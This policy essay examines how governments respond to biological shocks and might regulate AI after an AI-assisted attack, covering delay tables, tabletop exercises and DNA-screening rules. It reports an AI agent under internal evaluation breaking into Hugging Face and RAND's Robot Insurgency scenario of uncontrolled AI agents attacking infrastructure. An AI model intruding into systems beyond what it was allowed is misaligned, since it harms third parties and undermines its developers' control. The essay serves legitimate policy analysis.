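Health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. The first American emergency spending law, worth $8.3 billion, followed on 6 March 2020. Restrictions on research took years, although the idea predated the pandemic. In October 2014, after a run of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments expected to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review process.

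COVID-19 revived the argument over risky research because some people suspected the virus had escaped from a laboratory. A law of 29 December 2022, part of a large spending bill, barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens by foreign institutions in "countries of concern". In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a stricter oversight policy for risky research, to take effect a year later. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the policy was due to take effect.

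That order of 5 May 2025 ended federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, including China. It also paused federal funding of such research in the United States until officials had written a new policy, which was due within 120 days. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order left research without federal money to a later strategy.

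The order came more than five years after the outbreak. Investigators still hadn't settled the origin of the virus, but a new president had taken office, and the official view of the theory that it came from a laboratory had changed with him. In Kingdon's terms, the election rather than the epidemic opened the policy window. Because the order rests on the president's authority and not on a statute, a later president could revoke it.

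### Typical delays, and the cases that are easy to forget

The table counts days from the first official confirmation of the outbreak or poisoning, the same starting point as the 30-day, one-year and three-year forecast windows.

| Shock | Harm | Control that followed | Delay | Text existed before? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sarin attack (Japan) | At least 13 dead, thousands hurt | Chemical weapons law, 5 April 1995 | 16 days | Yes, for a treaty | In force |
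| Same | Same | Sarin law, 21 April 1995 | 32 days | No, but short | In force |
| Tokyo, with Oklahoma City and the Harris case (US) | As above; 168 dead in Oklahoma City | Controls on transfers of listed pathogens, April 1996 | 401 days; applied after 757 | The wider bill, but not the pathogen section | Absorbed into the 2002 system |
| Anthrax letters, after 11 September (US) | 5 dead, 17 ill | Patriot Act possession offences, October 2001 | 22 days | Largely | Offences in force; some surveillance powers lapsed |
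| Same | Same | Bioterrorism Act, June 2002 | 251 days; applied after 491 | Partly, in the 1996 rules | In force |
| COVID-19 (US) | Over 7 million reported deaths worldwide | Bar on some foreign research funding, December 2022 | 1,094 days | Partly | In force |
| Same | Same | Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | 1,952 days | Partly, in the 2014 pause | Revocable by any president |

The median delay across the seven measures is 251 days, but three came within about a month and the other four took between eight months and more than five years. The median for the four American statutes is 326 days. The fast measures created crimes or used a text that was already finished. The two American laws that put new duties on laboratories each took at least eight months to pass, and agencies then needed another 240 days in one case and 356 in the other before the duties applied.

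The last column also shows that the panic-and-neglect story is only partly true. Money and attention faded after these crises, but most of the legal controls stayed, and the American pathogen rules expanded. Neglect seems to hurt budgets more than regulations, perhaps because budgets need a vote every year, while rules stay in force unless there is a vote to remove them.

The table is also biased because every case in it is remembered for leading to a control. Anyone who based a forecast on it would conclude that governments always act eventually.

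Some omitted cases are fairly easy to find. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on salad bars in an Oregon town and made 751 people ill. They had bought the bacteria from a commercial supplier, and yet the federal government did not regulate such purchases for another twelve years. Matsumoto belongs on the list too. After the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, Congress voted billions of dollars within months and added no new controls on pathogens in response to either. (The 2014 research pause came during the Ebola epidemic, but laboratory accidents were the reason for it.)

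Adding these four gives eight cases, with the Japanese and American responses to Tokyo counted separately.

| New binding controls on dangerous agents or research | Only the cases that led to controls | With the four omitted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Within one year | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Within three years | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |

The base rates of about 25% within one year and 50% within three years are rough. The American response to the Tokyo attack missed the one-year cutoff by five weeks, and the COVID-19 law met the three-year cutoff by two days. Other cases have surely been forgotten, and including them would lower the rates. However, several of the eight cases did little harm or were natural epidemics with nobody to blame, so they are poor guides to an attack that kills thousands.

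### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

The closest thing to an AI focusing event so far was a computer break-in that involved no pathogen and no deaths. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the company said the agent had been in an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI had not released the model.

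Members of Congress responded with a bill within two days. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful AI system slowed or shut down. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it as a response to the break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on audits and transparency for the developers of the most advanced models, was introduced the same day. It was not a response in the same sense, because its sponsors had taken it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), though Lieu and Moran presumably drew on earlier work too.

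People then attached the incident to whatever bills were already moving through Congress, as Kingdon's theory would predict. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, tried to add language on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In early September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). By the middle of the month, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

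None of the safety bills passed. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring a kill switch in advanced models. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and offered a committee to study superintelligent AI, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay. Paul has been one of the Senate's leading advocates of tighter control over gain-of-function research, so politicians who want strict rules for laboratories may not want them for software.

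Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a Semafor report that the talks owed most to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who had warned publicly about the dangers of AI, and less to the break-in. By mid-September, the window before the November elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

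Companies moved faster than legislators. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that as more incidents came to light that month, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and cancelled a release, and company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Four subscribers to AI services promptly sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Firms that agreed to hold back after a biological attack might face the same legal claim.

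Federal agencies mostly investigated and advised. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, and a new White House "Super Intelligence Force" has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 16 October three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The White House force also called on companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

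Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. A campaign group sued in California to stop the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, a suit that OpenAI called "completely without merit". At a Senate hearing the day after that suit, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, argued that developers should have to pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend.

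By the start of December, 133 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced AI models. The kill-switch bill was still in committee on 26 November. The Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act was rewriting it, and her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The AI-related bill that reached the president, on 1 December, speeds up approvals for projects on federal land, including data centres. It passed the House by 249 votes to 176 (KUNC, *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk*, 2026).

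California did legislate. On 9 September the governor signed two bills that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so this was another case in which bills already existed when the opportunity to pass them came.

The federal failure to pass a law is weaker evidence than it looks. Congress had not passed the Bioterrorism Act 133 days after the anthrax letters either, and the 2026 incident killed nobody and fell in an election year. The scope of the kill-switch bill may matter more. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers systems offered to other people and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The break-in began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill written in response might not have applied to it. The 1996 pathogen rule was similarly mismatched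 to the Tokyo attack.

### Would a biological attack bring strong AI rules?

The law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) that a high-profile AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up legislation and give lawmakers room for more sweeping measures. If a cyberattack could do that, a biological attack surely could too. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, hope to use such a moment. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development before there is the political will to use them. This matches Kingdon's advice to have the solution ready, but it is a recommendation and not a forecast.

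The opposite expectation, drawn from biodefence, is that politicians would treat the event as terrorism and a health emergency. They would fund vaccines and detection, lengthen prison sentences and pursue the attackers. Their response on AI would be limited to hearings, a commission and some voluntary standards.

The older cases support the sceptics' view of what governments do first. Congress voted emergency money within about three months of the first confirmed anthrax case and of the report from Wuhan, and within months of the other two epidemics. After attacks, governments created new criminal offences almost as quickly. Controls on the means of attack came later, if at all, and covered a fairly small community of laboratories that depended on government money and had little political influence. AI companies are far richer, and they can argue that restrictions would help China, an argument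 that already divided senators at the September hearing.

After both the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, governments restricted the source of the danger, which doesn't fit the sceptics' strongest general point, that little would touch the technology itself. It is harder to predict what legislators would see as the source of the danger in an AI-assisted attack. After the anthrax letters, Congress regulated laboratories, where the bacteria came from, but not the post that delivered them, which got detection equipment instead. If politicians see a chatbot as a source of dangerous knowledge, they might treat its developer like a laboratory. If they see it as a general service that a criminal happened to use, they would probably settle for monitoring and funding, and put the tougher rules on DNA suppliers.

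The contained case favours the first view, because investigators could publish the worst of the attacker's chat logs. The pandemic case favours the second, because Congress would probably have used up its energy responding to the disease before anyone could show that a model had helped.

One reason to think AI rules would come faster than the pathogen rules did is that legislators already have draft bills, whereas American legislators had nothing comparable for pathogens in 1995. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November would require government reviews of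 powerful models before release, including for help with biological weapons. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, has circulated a draft, which Lau and colleagues describe, that would let a court block a model posing an imminent risk of a mass-casualty bioweapon.

The other reason is the November 2026 election, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A new cross-party House caucus on AI safety intends to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, so the organised group that Birkland thought necessary is forming. Crowell & Moring's lawyers warn that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Their warning is sensible for ordinary times, but three of the four American statutes in the table became law under divided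 government, in April 1996, October 2001 and June 2002.

None of the eight cases combines a deliberate attack with thousands of deaths on American soil. The closest precedent for that is 11 September 2001, when the attackers' weapon was the ordinary product of a large and politically connected industry. Aviation officials grounded civil flights within hours and let them resume two days later. Congress gave the airlines $15 billion in aid and loan guarantees, with limits on their liability, after 11 days, and on day 69 the president signed a law that put airport security screening under federal control. If AI followed this pattern, the government would briefly suspend its use, then protect the companies, and within a few months impose a strict but narrow set of security rules. The pattern depended on officials already having the power to ground planes. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar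 power over AI models, but in December 2026 it was still a bill.

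## What participants chose in simulated AI-enabled pandemics

No past event combined an engineered pandemic with an AI tool that people could blame for it. The closest substitute is a tabletop exercise, in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. Two exercises come near the subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit security organisation, held one with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. RAND ran the other, Viral Uplift, ten times with different players and published its findings in April 2026.

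### The Munich scenario

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Munich exercise. In the fictional country of Ankovia, an extremist group that includes trained scientists uses biological design tools to engineer a virus and releases it. The organisers presented the story in three parts, called moves, and the players discussed each one before hearing the next.

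| Date in the scenario | Cases | Deaths | What the players learned | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July 2026 | 54,712 | 821 | The virus has reached 13 countries and looks engineered; no treatment works | What biological design tools are, and how few safeguards they have |
| 12 August 2026 | 363,333 | 9,715 | The World Health Organization declares a pandemic emergency; investigators identify the group and confirm that it used the tools | The tools' particular risks and benefits |
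| 14 August 2027 | About 857 million | About 60 million | Distribution of a vaccine begins; an international commission of inquiry forms | How to prevent a repeat |

In the last move the players became members of the commission and had to recommend ways to stop anyone misusing such tools again.

The players considered specific rules only in the third move, 13 months after the first, so the exercise gives no evidence about how governments would regulate in the first 30 days and little about the first year. The fictional investigators also took only four weeks to find the culprits and confirm that they had used AI. The players therefore had the death toll of the pandemic case and the quick answers of the contained case, but in a real pandemic those answers would probably take longer. No company appeared in the scenario as the maker of the tools, so nobody had to decide what to do about a particular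 developer.

The players could not change the death toll either, because the organisers had already decided how well governments would handle the disease. Analysts at the consulting firm Deloitte built the epidemic model, which the report's appendix describes. It assumes that distancing and masks start on day 30 and cut transmission by 40%, and that a vaccine arrives on day 400. Most of the deaths in the model result from a shortage of ventilators, and it allots Africa 3.1 ventilators per 100,000 people, compared with 21.5 in the Americas. A pandemic like this would probably hit hardest in countries that have little power over AI developers.

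(The appendix also contains a slip. It puts global vaccination at 4 million doses a day and calls that close to the COVID-19 peak, which was about ten times higher. The scenario ends as vaccination begins, so this barely affects the toll.)

The 14 players were eminent and knew the subject. They included the Harvard scholar of government Graham Allison, the chair of a fund for epidemic vaccines, two people from Chinese organisations, and two from Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. Going by their listed titles, only the director of the German armed forces' microbiology institute worked for a government. Nobody came from a company that builds the leading chatbots.

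### How the players rated six options

The organisers gave the commission six courses of action. The players considered how effective and feasible each would be and how much useful science it would hold back, then said whether to adopt it, reject it or explore it further. A dash marks a rating that Severance and colleagues do not report.

| Option | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science | Reception |
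|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access to biological design tools | Moderate to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly | The most promising |
| Incentives, such as grants or tax breaks for responsible conduct | Potentially high within a country | Better nationally than internationally | Low | Supported |
| Built-in screening, so that a tool refuses or flags dangerous designs | Medium to high | Medium | – | Valuable but limited |
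| Codes of conduct | Doubtful | Easy | – | Disputed |
| Punishment for misuse | Disputed | Doubtful internationally | – | The most divisive |
| Controls on the data used to train the tools | Disputed | Low | High | Most would reject it or explore it only narrowly |

Severance and colleagues give these ratings in words, with no scores or vote counts, so the order is approximate, although the top and bottom places are clear enough.

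Managed access did well partly because its requirements can vary with a tool's risk. Users might only have to register for a low-risk tool, while a powerful one might require proof of institutional affiliation, scientific credentials and a description of the project. Some academics prefer to publish their tools openly because this makes them easy to get, check and maintain, but the players argued that a managed service could offer much the same benefits. They worried that researchers in some regions might be shut out, and they wanted scientists to help design the system so that other scientists would trust it.

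Support for incentives rested on power that funders already have, such as making grants conditional on compliance with biosecurity rules. President Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research similarly threatens violators with the loss of funding. This option is worth taking seriously in forecasts because it needs no new regulator and often no new statute, but it doesn't affect developers who take no public money.

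Players thought built-in screening would be effective if someone could get it working, but one said current tools "aren't very good". Several feared that codes of conduct would become "security theater". Some believed punishment would work as a deterrent, while others doubted that countries could ever agree on how to enforce it.

The players rejected data controls mostly for a reason that did not apply to the option they were given. They objected that the biological data needed for training is already spread across public databases, but the organisers had defined the option to cover only data that is not yet public or has yet to be generated. The players said little about either kind, so a government that wanted to restrict new, sensitive datasets could fairly say that this panel never considered the idea.

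None of the six options would suspend an AI model, require a licence to release one, or stop a developer from publishing its parameters. None would make synthesis screening compulsory either, although the players praised DNA makers for screening voluntarily. The exercise therefore shows which of these fairly gentle measures, all concerning biological design tools, the players preferred, but not whether they would have banned something.

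### What the commission wanted instead of new regimes

No player favoured waiting to see what happened. The players agreed that existing security arrangements could not cope with AI-enabled biological threats, and that the Biological Weapons Convention and the World Health Organization lacked the technical expertise and speed needed. They still preferred to improve existing regimes, with an international forum for sharing risk assessments, rather than create entirely new ones.

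Participants also warned that hasty or blanket restrictions could hamper research, miss the real weaknesses and give the public a false sense of security. They said rules should apply at the few steps an attacker cannot avoid and should fit the type of attacker. One player suggested learning from cryptocurrency regulation, where authorities have experience tracing illicit transactions.

The players' most surprising conclusion was that developers of biological design tools should take the lead, through their own norms and technical safeguards, arguing that developers understand the tools much better than regulators do. They pointed to companies that make synthetic DNA, which set up common screening standards partly out of self-interest, because a firm whose product ended up in a weapon could face ruinous lawsuits and harsh new laws.

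The Munich players' preference for self-governance is probably the least useful part of the exercise for predicting a real response. They were trying to prevent a pandemic and had not lived through one. A commission sitting after 60 million deaths seems very unlikely to leave developers in charge. Congress did not leave laboratories to regulate themselves even after the anthrax letters, which killed five people.

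NTI had an interest in the result because it already campaigned for managed access in some form. Its summary of the exercise, credited to O'Prey and Teran, appears alongside an NTI framework that describes managed access as critical for reducing the risk. This does not make the players' judgment wrong, but NTI also chose the players, wrote the options and described the results. Severance and colleagues do keep their own four recommendations separate from the players' views. They recommend research funding, national AI safety institutes, a global platform for good practice and greater use of AI in biodefence, none of which would compel a developer to do anything.

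### RAND's Viral Uplift exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten runs with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a global pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Because the release is accidental, the scenario falls outside the definition of an AI-assisted biological attack. The players had to worry more about further releases than about punishing anyone for the first.

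What they recommended depended on how they judged four matters:

- whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally
- whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threat actors
- at what point the United States should escalate, and what would deter an enemy
- how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security

The disagreement over whether to restrict models or pursue attackers matters most for AI regulation. Restricting models makes sense if many unknown people could become attackers and few enough people have the capability that it can still be contained, while pursuing attackers makes sense if they are few and intelligence agencies can find them. One of the Munich players said that states usually have the expertise already and so gain less from AI, in which case limits on models would mostly stop amateurs and small groups.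 Another thought AI would help small groups more with attack and states more with defence, which is an argument for governments to use AI heavily themselves.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a digest of RAND's report, reports the outcome as a conclusion that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. It adds that players preferred to build resilience through treatments, partnerships with companies and better detection of threats, and thought that governments needed both to restrict access and to target malicious actors. In the main findings of the RAND report itself, Shenk and colleagues emphasize disagreement more than any conclusion. Their clearest result is that players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most urgent need.

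That ranking matches what Congress did after real outbreaks and attacks, when it funded preparedness before it passed controls. It also suggests that AI rules could lose out even if no one opposes them, because officials may spend their limited time on surveillance, vaccines and intelligence, which look useful whatever they believe about AI.

In the contained case, once police have arrested a small group, officials have a target other than the AI model, and those who want to leave developers alone can say that the system worked. But the same investigation would also reveal the chat logs, so identifying the attacker quickly could strengthen either side of the argument that divided RAND's players.

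### Attribution and leverage in other crises

Viral Uplift belongs to a larger series about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people, who need no preparation, spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, experts brief the players on a crisis in two turns, and fictional staff present possible courses of action. The players then recommend a response.

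In the four runs of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack strikes vehicles, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they thought the United States should treat it as an act of war and prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted rapid Chinese help in locking down networks. These responses conflicted, because they could not prepare to fight China while seeking its close cooperation.

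Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. After a biological attack, the same would be true of early warning and treatments. But before ordering action against a particular AI model, officials must know which model the attacker used. The players also found that the government was poorly equipped to shut systems down selectively and would need the companies' cooperation.

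RAND Europe's exercises come closer to testing whether it matters how a developer distributes its model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had state backing and funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with equal capabilities, few safety constraints and published parameters. The officials then lost the leverage they had held over a developer in the first turn.

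Participants struggled even in the first turn. To act against FlowGPT's developer, they would have had to admit that the government had failed and harm a national asset. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. They spent much of their time arguing about whether the situation counted as a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. A pandemic would settle that argument quickly, but officials would still have to agree on whether AI had caused it.

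### Reading an exercise as a forecast

Girven describes the aim of RAND's series as "not prediction but preparedness". A forecaster who uses the exercises anyway has to allow for several distortions, which do not all bias the forecast in the same direction.

Exercises probably understate how ready governments are to use blunt measures, because the players are largely experts rather than politicians. Across the four runs of Robot Insurgency, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, analysts filled 11 of the 12 seats, and nine of them were junior. Analysts can see how much harmless work a broad rule would disrupt, and they don't have to face angry voters. The players discussed the public's reaction in only two of the four runs. The June 2026 directive against two Anthropic models came without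 any biological attack, and the Munich players would presumably have called it a blanket restriction.

The absence of lobbyists at Munich made managed access look easier than it would if companies that stood to lose customers had taken part. Nobody spoke for a chatbot developer threatening to sue or move abroad, and no legislator had a large data centre in the district. The attackers also did not adapt to the players' choices. In *Red Kraken*, a cyber exercise from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, an AI agent playing China did adapt, moving from disrupting American logistics systems to corrupting the information behind decisions. Success in an exercise without such an opponent is weak evidence that a measure would work in a real attack.

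Including elected politicians would solve only part of the problem. Defense One (2026) covered a war game about Chinese cyberattacks in which lawmakers and their staff took part, and reporters had to leave the room so the players could speak more candidly. What legislators say in private may be a good guide to their beliefs but not to how they would vote in public after an attack.

The number of players also overstates the amount of evidence. Fourteen people who spend a session listening to one another provide closer to one observation than to 14. RAND's ten runs of Viral Uplift are better in this respect, but RAND's analysts, not the players, pick out the key issues from the notes. The two exercises also share people and funding. A RAND scientist sat on the Munich panel, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for that exercise and has also given money to the RAND centre behind the series,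 though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. Managed access was the Munich favourite and is also among RAND's nine safeguards, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups were unconnected.

Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might receive a new capability, such as a fast way to attribute an attack. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would come closer to an experiment, particularly if RAND assigned players at random and kept everything else the same. The team made small changes to the scenario and the options over the first four runs.

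Even an accurate forecast of what advisers would recommend would not show which recommendations would become law. The commission on the 11 September attacks reported in July 2004, and within five months Congress had created the post of director of national intelligence that it proposed, but Congress largely ignored its advice to reorganise the committees that oversee intelligence. After COVID-19, Congress never set up a comparable national commission, despite bipartisan proposals for one. The Munich scenario's final discussion assumed that a commission was already in place, although setting one up is one of the steps most likely to fail.

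### The findings that hold up

The findings about what governments can do are more reliable than those about what players preferred. Any government has less control over a model once its parameters are published, whoever is in the cabinet, and senior officials in three countries ran into this problem. Governments also depended on AI companies for technical facts in exercises with different players and crises, including Robot Insurgency and the European sessions. Players in another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, wanted credible technical verification of the kind that would reduce this dependence. In the first month after an attack, a government would probably base any order against a model on the developer's account of what the model had done.

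Attribution is important for foreign policy, where the possible responses are mutually exclusive. It matters less for domestic law, because legislators who accepted that AI had helped could regulate chatbots or DNA makers without knowing who the culprit was, as they did with laboratories in 2002.

The Munich participants' verdict on managed access is useful mainly as evidence of what would be proposed after an attack. The participants resemble Kingdon's specialists, who advise committees and write model legislation. Managed access would therefore very likely appear in proposals, particularly if the attack involved a biological design tool. Whether it passed would depend on people who did not take part in the exercise.

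Participants' dislike of new regimes is convincing only at the international level, where even the anthrax letters changed little. In the United States, Congress responded to the 11 September attacks by creating the Department of Homeland Security within 14 months, and the department is about as large as any new institution the American government has built in decades.

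## Mandatory screening of DNA orders in the United States

American officials have done more groundwork for mandatory screening of DNA orders than for any other new regulation they might adopt after an AI-assisted biological attack. Laboratories order custom DNA and RNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. No federal law requires the company to check every sequence or find out who is buying it, though many large suppliers do both. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, and bills in Congress would extend the requirement to the whole American market.

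### How a supplier checks an order

The supplier first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Regulators call a worrying match a "sequence of concern". Under the 2024 federal framework, a sequence counted as one if its closest match came from an agent on the government's control lists, unless an unregulated organism had exactly the same sequence, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Without that exception the software would flag many harmless orders, because dangerous microbes share genes with harmless relatives.

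If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes this routine in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Stricter schemes also require suppliers to check every customer's identity, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep records for years. After an attack, investigators could search those records for the buyer, even if the screening had failed.

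Software can clear most orders. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, explained in WNYC's *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper* that the expense comes from near-matches, which take up a highly paid employee's time. She said the price of genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, so screening takes a growing share of what a supplier earns on each order.

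Comparison with known sequences works best when a threat resembles something already in the database. AI tools can design sequences that look less familiar, and in October 2025 researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned proteins had got past suppliers' software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A law that required one particular screening method would therefore go out of date quickly.

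### From voluntary practice to a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, which showed that a virus could be rebuilt from its published sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by government and private groups. By the mid-2000s private groups had written screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, and many specialists wanted screening to stay voluntary. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take too long to write and are hard to update as technology changes, and recommended industry guidelines with government encouragement.

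The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in 2010, after a 60-day consultation that drew 22 responses. Revised guidance in 2023 also covered customers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in a user's own laboratory. It recommended that these manufacturers check sequences before the machine makes them, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office.

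On 29 April 2024 the Biden White House said that laboratories with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the screening framework. A year later President Trump, in an order on risky biological research, told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Weathers (2025) urged Congress to write screening into law so that suppliers would not suffer "policy whiplash" whenever the presidency changed hands.

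The replacement took 18 months, and in the meantime it was unclear how far the old framework still applied. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes the administration as having "nixed" it, but its timetable formally remained in place, with a stricter standard due on 13 October 2026. From that date, suppliers had to screen for sequences with dangerous functions, as well as those resembling something on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360 that officials had not issued the guidance they had promised to make this workable.

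On 5 November, 23 days after the deadline, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy only from "Adherent Suppliers". These suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Their screening software must pass tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whereas the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves. HHS and the agriculture department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

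A university can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements can also bring liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. That is a large gap, because a lone attacker spending his own money receives no federal grant. The policy would affect him only if his supplier had chosen to qualify and also screened its private customers, which NTI says is not required. Gronvall told *Science* that machines already in use are another gap, since the policy covers only new ones and merely encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. In the same article, Drew Endy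 of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for a heavy workload on a short schedule. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises the article for Chinese readers.

### The bills in Congress

The most complete proposal is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January. It would give the commerce secretary one year to write binding rules.

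| | White House policy, November 2026 | Cotton–Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Every firm that makes and sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or sells synthesis machines, to people in the United States |
| Customer check | Yes | Yes |
| Records | At least eight years | No express duty |
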